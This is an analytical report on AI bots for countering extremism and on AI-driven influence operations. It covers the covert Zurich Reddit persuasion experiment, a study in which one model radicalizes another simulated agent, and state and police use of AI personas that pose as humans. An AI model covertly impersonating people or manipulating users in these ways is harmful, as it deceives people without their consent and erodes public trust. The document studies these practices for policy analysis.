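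The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators learned of the study only after it had ended. They complained to the university that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent, sometimes on very painful subjects. Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment before posting it, and that the experiment would not have worked if users had known about it. The researchers decided not to publish after the university issued a warning.

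The experiment is good evidence that language models can argue persuasively among real users who aren't paid to take part. It is much weaker evidence that disguise helps, because it had no comparison group of openly labelled AI accounts to show how much the invented identities contributed. A delta is also a public courtesy on a forum where members ask others to argue with them, which few people who post in support of ISIL do.

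The ethical objections apply more strongly to a government. The Zurich team was studying persuasion and planned to tell users afterwards. A covert government programme would secretly try to persuade people for as long as it could, and it would need the same kind of personal profiles to do this well.

### Replies in public

A bot that answers an extremist in public also reaches everyone else reading the thread. Such replies are a form of counterspeech, the practice of answering hateful content instead of removing it. In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot called Civilbot to see how it affected these bystanders. Each participant chose eight topics and, for each one, read a hateful post and a reply from Civilbot in a different style. The styles varied in whether the bot asked a question, whether its tone was friendly or critical, and whether it appealed to reason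 or emotion.

Participants generally found Civilbot credible, but thought its reasoning too shallow to be very persuasive. Appeals to reason worked better than appeals to emotion, especially in a friendly tone. The effects on people's willingness to join in were small and mixed. A good reply could encourage someone to speak up or make them feel that the bot had already done it for them. A bad reply put some people off and provoked others into answering properly themselves. The study measured what participants said they would do, and Wang and colleagues had recruited people who already opposed hate speech and usually kept quiet about it, so the results offer little evidence about bystanders who half agree with the post.

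Evidence from outside the laboratory is patchy. Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content*, sorted replies to toxic posts into 25 strategies in five groups: defusing or distracting, engaging with the speaker's perspective, finding shared values, standing up for victims, and offering facts. They found that many studies didn't define the strategy they were testing, and that programmes often counted views or likes, which don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Humour eased hostility in online games. But in an experiment with two one-minute videos, the humorous one was no better than the serious one at reducing harmful attitudes, and in some cases it left viewers quicker to react to hateful content.

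One study in the review looked at Reconquista Internet, a German volunteer group that replied to an organised far-right "troll army". It found that posting facts had limited effect and could raise tensions. This seems to conflict with the debating experiments, where facts were the AI's main strength. The difference is probably due to the setting, since a correction made in front of two organised camps is a public challenge as well as information, unlike one made in a private chat about policy. The finding fits RAND's preference for one-to-one conversation fairly well, although another study of the same group found its efforts effective.

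### Extremist beliefs and violence

Conspiracy theories are probably the closest thing to extremist beliefs that researchers have tested in large trials of AI dialogue. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had a language model argue against it with evidence tailored to their answers. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. This is encouraging because people had long thought such beliefs nearly immune to argument. However, Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so an extremist recruiter could use the same method.

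Support for a violent group may be harder to shift. Blasiak, Risius and Matook (2021), in *Conceptualising Social Bots for Countering Online Extremist Messages*, draw on research that traces radicalization to a person's need to feel significant, a story that justifies violence, and a network of people who endorse that story. Argument mostly addresses the story. Someone who gets their friends and sense of purpose from ISIL has more to lose by changing their mind than someone who doubts the moon landing. The paper cites the RAND report and proposes an experiment in which openly identifiable bots would comment under posts expressing far-right views, but it reports no results.

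Even a successful trial of that kind would measure only attitudes. Nearly all of the experiments above measured stated opinion, though Munger measured online behaviour and the Save the Children study measured small donations. None measured violence, and a direct test may be impractical. If 100 people in a million will commit an attack, as in the earlier hypothetical, a trial would need roughly 470,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a bot that halved the number of attackers. Any claim that a bot prevents terrorism will have to rest on weaker evidence linking opinions to online behaviour, and online behaviour to violence. Researchers know least about the second link.

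### Whether the bots could be radicalized

Microsoft's Tay was an obvious precedent for the interviewee's warning about radicalized bots. Users of the message board 4chan had set out to corrupt it. Xiaoice talked with ten million people in its first 72 hours without a similar incident, but in private chats and small groups, where a crowd could not easily gang up on it. A Microsoft manager also cited self-censorship on the Chinese internet. Since the platform, country and users all differed, the comparison can't show which difference protected Xiaoice.

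Tay learned from the people it talked to, so trolls could spoil it for everyone. A developer can now prevent this by using a language model that stays the same between conversations, but the model can still drift within a single conversation. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues had two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, talk for 30 turns. One played a character based on one of 3,309 respondents to an American social survey, and the other tried to make one of the character's beliefs more extreme. Every five turns, they asked the character how much the belief mattered, how much time and money it would give to the cause, and whether it would support violent protest or go to war for it. The answers on every measure became more extreme than in neutral conversations. The effect was larger when the influencer worked on a belief that the character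 already considered important.

The beliefs were statements such as "Retirement enhances quality of life", so a character's readiness to go to war over them is stronger evidence about a small model's suggestibility than about terrorism. The researchers also didn't instruct the character to resist. A bot instructed to argue against ISIL should be harder to sway, especially if it runs on a stronger model.

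The result is more worrying for RAND's masquerade and mousetrap bots, which pose as recruits or supporters. These bots need a character with extremist sympathies, which the recruiters they meet will reinforce throughout the conversation. The bot could end up encouraging real extremists in the same chat. A matchmaker bot makes one introduction and hands over to a person, so it has far fewer turns in which to drift.

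## What exposed operations show about secrecy and precedent

Interviewees repeatedly warned Marcellino and colleagues that the public would learn of an American bot programme, and that it was "a matter of when, not if." The team itself worried that American bots could set a lasting precedent for other governments, though it conceded that no particular American action was sure to become a norm. Most of those interviews took place ten years ago, so both predictions can now be compared with what has happened since.

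The record isn't enough to fully test the first one, because nobody can count the operations that stayed secret. If each covert operation had a one-in-five chance of exposure every year, about a third would still be secret after five years, and the known cases could look just as they do now. Those cases are more useful for learning how operations come to light, how long it takes, and who bears the consequences.

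### American sock puppets before generative AI

In the summer of 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts and gave the data to Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory. Their report, *Unheard Voice* (2022), describes a series of covert campaigns over almost five years that promoted American interests in Central Asia, Afghanistan, Iran and the Arabic-speaking Middle East. Some of the posts argued against extremism, so the campaigns are probably the closest public example of the disguised messaging the RAND team had considered. Neither company named a sponsor at first, but in November 2022 Meta said it had found links to people associated with the US military.

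The accounts were sock puppets, and AI played a minor role. The operators used AI-generated faces for invented people and set up sham news outlets. Software probably did some of the posting, since accounts in three of the four groups almost always posted in the first second of a minute. But the activity ended before ChatGPT's release, and people almost certainly wrote most of the text.

Few people engaged with the covert accounts. Only 19 percent had more than 1,000 followers, and the average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Two videos from the Central Asian campaign did go viral on Facebook, with hundreds of thousands of views each. One was about Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols. The other probably did little to advance American foreign policy, since it showed an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert.

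The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a connection to the US military. This is weak evidence against the view that an American label makes a message worthless, because people also follow accounts they distrust, and an official account may have had years of promotion. The covert accounts did reach some hostile readers. Among their best-connected followers, Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory found about as many in communities that supported the Iranian government as in communities that opposed it. Still, if disguise helps a message get a hearing, the covert accounts should have drawn a larger audience than they did.

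The second case did more obvious harm. According to Reuters' *Special Report* of June 2024, the US military ran a secret campaign during the COVID-19 pandemic to discredit Chinese aid to the Philippines. Accounts posing as Filipinos disparaged Chinese face masks, test kits and Sinovac, the first vaccine to become available there. Reuters identified at least 300 such accounts on X. The military's psychological operations centre in Tampa ran the programme, and the Pentagon overrode strong objections from senior American diplomats in the region. "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud," one officer involved told Reuters. The accounts were again sock puppets, and Reuters' findings don't depend on any use of AI.

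Both cases fit the interviewees' prediction, but discovery took years. One account in the Afghan group began tweeting in October 2017, nearly five years before the takedown. The vaccine campaign started in 2020 and ended in 2021, three years before Reuters reported it. An officer who wants to influence a particular crisis might reasonably think that is long enough to stay secret.

Temporary secrecy is less useful to a counter-radicalization programme, because the programme depends on people continuing to trust whoever approaches them. When a covert campaign fails, the harm often falls on people who did not run it. Filipino health workers had to persuade people to accept vaccines, and American diplomats had to deal with the Philippine government afterwards. The Pentagon also faced some consequences, ordering a review of its clandestine online operations after the 2022 takedowns. Nobody seems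 to have measured how much either exposure reduced the targeted people's trust in the United States, which is the damage RAND's interviewees feared most.

Keeping an operation small would not have protected it from every kind of discovery. Platforms caught the accounts in the 2022 study, while reporters uncovered the vaccine campaign with help from people who had worked on it. An industry expert told RAND that a small operation is much harder to detect, but the expert was talking about software, and former officials can still tell journalists about one.

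### Wish lists, police personas and paid influencers

Public evidence that the US military wants AI for influence operations is much stronger than evidence that it uses AI for them. Biddle (2025) reported in *Pentagon Document* on a Special Operations Command wish list of technology to buy within five to seven years. The command wanted AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, "to increase the scale of influence operations" overseas. It reasoned that people can't keep up with online conversation. It also wanted to "suppress dissenting arguments," which goes well beyond offering an alternative to a recruiter's message.

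A spokesman told Biddle that the command's AI tools require human oversight and decision-making, and that its online influence work does not target Americans. That oversight may be hard to reconcile with the reason for buying the system. If a person approves each message, the system is something like RAND's prompter bot and can respond only as fast as the staff can read. If people only set the goals and check samples, it can respond in real time, but a false or inflammatory post may go out before any of the staff see it.

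An earlier request was more explicit about disguise. The Intercept reported in October 2024 that another special operations command wanted technology to create online personas, with photographs and video, that looked human but did not belong to real people. Both requests show what the commands hoped to buy, but not whether any contractor delivered it or whether it worked.

American police have gone further. In April 2025, 404 Media and Wired reported that a company called Massive Blue was selling police an AI system named Overwatch, which uses fake personas to talk to suspects online and by text message. The sample personas included a "radicalized" protester and a child for traffickers to approach. Pinal County, Arizona, had agreed to pay about $360,000 for the system. By the summer of 2024, it had not led to any known arrests.

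These personas closely resemble the RAND study's harvest and mousetrap bots. The RAND team considered such bots extremely risky even against ISIL supporters abroad, and doubted that they would uncover plans for an attack, since serious plotters would use more secure channels. Police use the personas on people in the United States, where the privacy and entrapment problems are worst. Unlike a persona aimed at child traffickers, who are committing a recognisable crime, one that befriends protesters targets people exercising a constitutional right. It is hard to see what would count as success there other than someone agreeing to do something illegal.

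The largest audiences in the American cases belong to real people. Techdirt's *Cool Cool Cool* (2026) quotes a Washington Post investigation of 30 August 2026, which reported that the Pentagon had secretly given government roles to conservative military veterans who defended Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth online. Three retired colonels the Post named had between 135,000 and almost 620,000 followers each on X. The Pentagon hid its connection to the colonels, but they are not bots or sock puppets, and nothing in the reporting suggests that AI wrote their posts.

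A government can hide its role by working through a known commentator instead of inventing a persona. This may work better because the commentator's followers already trust them. Rules that require bots to identify themselves would not apply.

### Whether other governments followed

Marcellino expected China to take up generative AI for this purpose. In *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media Manipulation 3.0* (2023), he and four RAND colleagues argued that operators had been forced to choose between cheap, crude bots and convincing but much more expensive human trolls. A language model could produce convincing posts in bulk, which would make it practical to fake a grassroots movement. They used the Chinese military as their main example but thought that Russia, Iran and capable non-state groups could do the same.

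Something like this has since happened. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues (2025) discuss documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, that describe a "Smart Propaganda System". It collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas, and its targets include Hong Kong and Taiwan. The documents may overstate what the system can do. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reports that Iran, China and groups in Israel had already used hundreds of AI agents to open fake accounts and coordinate posts with very little human help. American officials and security researchers described the campaigns as crude.

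The more successful campaigns still relied heavily on people. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind two operations, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian group had invented a woman named Mia Clark to head a research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre hired local staff who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and that much of what it published was the staff's own research. The operators also used AI to help produce fakes, including audio of a Bolivian water company employee warning that the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz, a claim the government had to deny.

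OpenAI scores such campaigns from 1 to 6 for impact, and most get a 1 or 2. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reports that the Russian operation got a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. The Iranian operation used at least seven fake journalists to place almost 100 articles in small and medium-sized outlets, though readers often ignored the articles. The scores reflect how far a story spread, including whether it prompted fact-checks and official denials. A government may deny a rumour that hardly anyone believes, so even a 5 doesn't show that public opinion changed. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, similarly argues that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question.

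Some propagandists may not need to change opinions. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University studied 11 invented Russian stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. Almost no posts about Zelenskyy had mentioned "Cartier" before one of the stories appeared, so the researchers could measure that story's spread by counting posts that contained both words. Each story accounted on average for about 8 percent of all discussion of Zelenskyy on X in the following week, they told Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*.

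That is a large share, and distracting people from the war with a fictitious Bugatti may have been all Moscow wanted. Counter-radicalization is harder, because a programme that fills 8 percent of a conversation about ISIL has achieved little if just as many people join the group.

This evidence does not establish that other governments learned the practice from Washington. The RAND report cites 2016 research that listed 16 countries where bots had already been used for political purposes, including Russia, China, Iran and the United States. An American example was available early, since the Guardian had reported in 2011 that US Central Command was buying software to let one operator run up to ten false identities. But governments with access to the same cheap technology could easily have arrived at the idea on their own. *Dr. Li Bicheng, or How China Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Social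 Media Manipulation* (2024), which Marcellino co-wrote, traces Chinese military interest in social bots through Li's career as a researcher. Li proposed AI-run accounts before the American accounts were exposed in 2022.

Chinese operations can also influence American ones. Reuters described the Pentagon's vaccine campaign in the Philippines as payback for Beijing's efforts to blame the United States for the pandemic. An officer planning the next Chinese campaign could likewise justify it as a response to the American one. Retaliation can continue this way even if neither side treats the other's operations as a model.

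The evidence that rivals cite American conduct is better. After the 2022 study came out, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily ran an article on the deceptive accounts and their likely American origin. The government official RAND interviewed had feared roughly this when warning about hypocrisy. The episode gives Beijing a ready answer to American complaints, though Beijing probably would not have run fewer fake accounts without it.

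### Whether detection is still ahead

When the RAND team advised putting detection before disguise, interviewees thought the detectors were ahead for the moment. One company that made social media management tools had added a filter to stop ISIL from registering bots in bulk. Someone then offered its chief security officer a six-figure sum to let the accounts through, which suggests that the filter worked. But the evidence was mixed even then, since Facebook suspended only 20 percent of the University of British Columbia's fake accounts, and only after users had reported them.

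Bots of that period were often recognizable by their new accounts, few real friends or inhumanly regular activity. Language models have since removed another clue, clumsy writing. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports that Russian and Chinese accounts now behave more like people, partly to avoid the platforms' detection systems. The company says its models can still identify such accounts on X with high confidence, but it has an interest in saying so because it sells this kind of analysis. Reddit moderators missed the Zurich experiment's AI accounts for months.

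The Russian operators used ChatGPT for their office work, so OpenAI could see the internal reports they generated about pay scales and whom to hire and fire. These reports helped OpenAI work out that the Russians probably controlled the research centre. An investigator who saw only the centre's public posts would have had far less evidence. AI companies lose this access when operators run a model on their own computers, as the groups described by Frenkel and colleagues did with freely available Chinese models.

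Nobody outside the platforms can say with confidence which side is ahead. X recently took down a network of 200,000 accounts, which could mean that its detection is good or that many bots had got in. Warren and Linvill worked mainly from counts of posts, at a time when X's data has become more expensive and complicated for researchers to access. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026), members of Congress asked the platforms in October 2025 for figures on how common bots are. Without such figures, it is hard to judge from the number of bots a platform removed how many it missed.

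RAND's preference for detection makes sense even if many bots evade the detectors, because a detector that misses half of an enemy's bots is still useful, while a bot whose disguise fails can discredit its owner. But as fake accounts come to resemble real ones, the exposer bot, one of the team's favourite designs, becomes riskier because it will wrongly accuse more real people. If an American government bot called a genuine foreign critic a Russian troll, the mistake would help Moscow.

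### What became of the RAND study's advice

No government is publicly known to have built a bot programme on the RAND model. A classified programme could have used the study, and officials may have borrowed its vocabulary without saying so. But the study's visible influence is mostly in later research, such as the experiment that Blasiak and colleagues proposed.

The State Department's Global Engagement Center, one likely home for the work, no longer exists. One of its senior data scientists had given the RAND team technical help, and its job of countering both extremist and foreign state propaganda matched the study's two intended uses. When it closed, the department moved some of the center's work to a smaller office. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed that office in April 2025, accusing the center of helping to censor Americans. The Cipher Brief's *The Last Undefended Perimeter* describes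 the federal bodies built to track and counter foreign influence operations as in transition, with no successor system yet in place.

The closures also removed one of the agencies that might have tested an open bot with a civilian partner. Military commands still want AI for influence work, but Special Operations Command would be a poor sponsor for a matchmaker bot, which must be credibly independent of American police and intelligence agencies.
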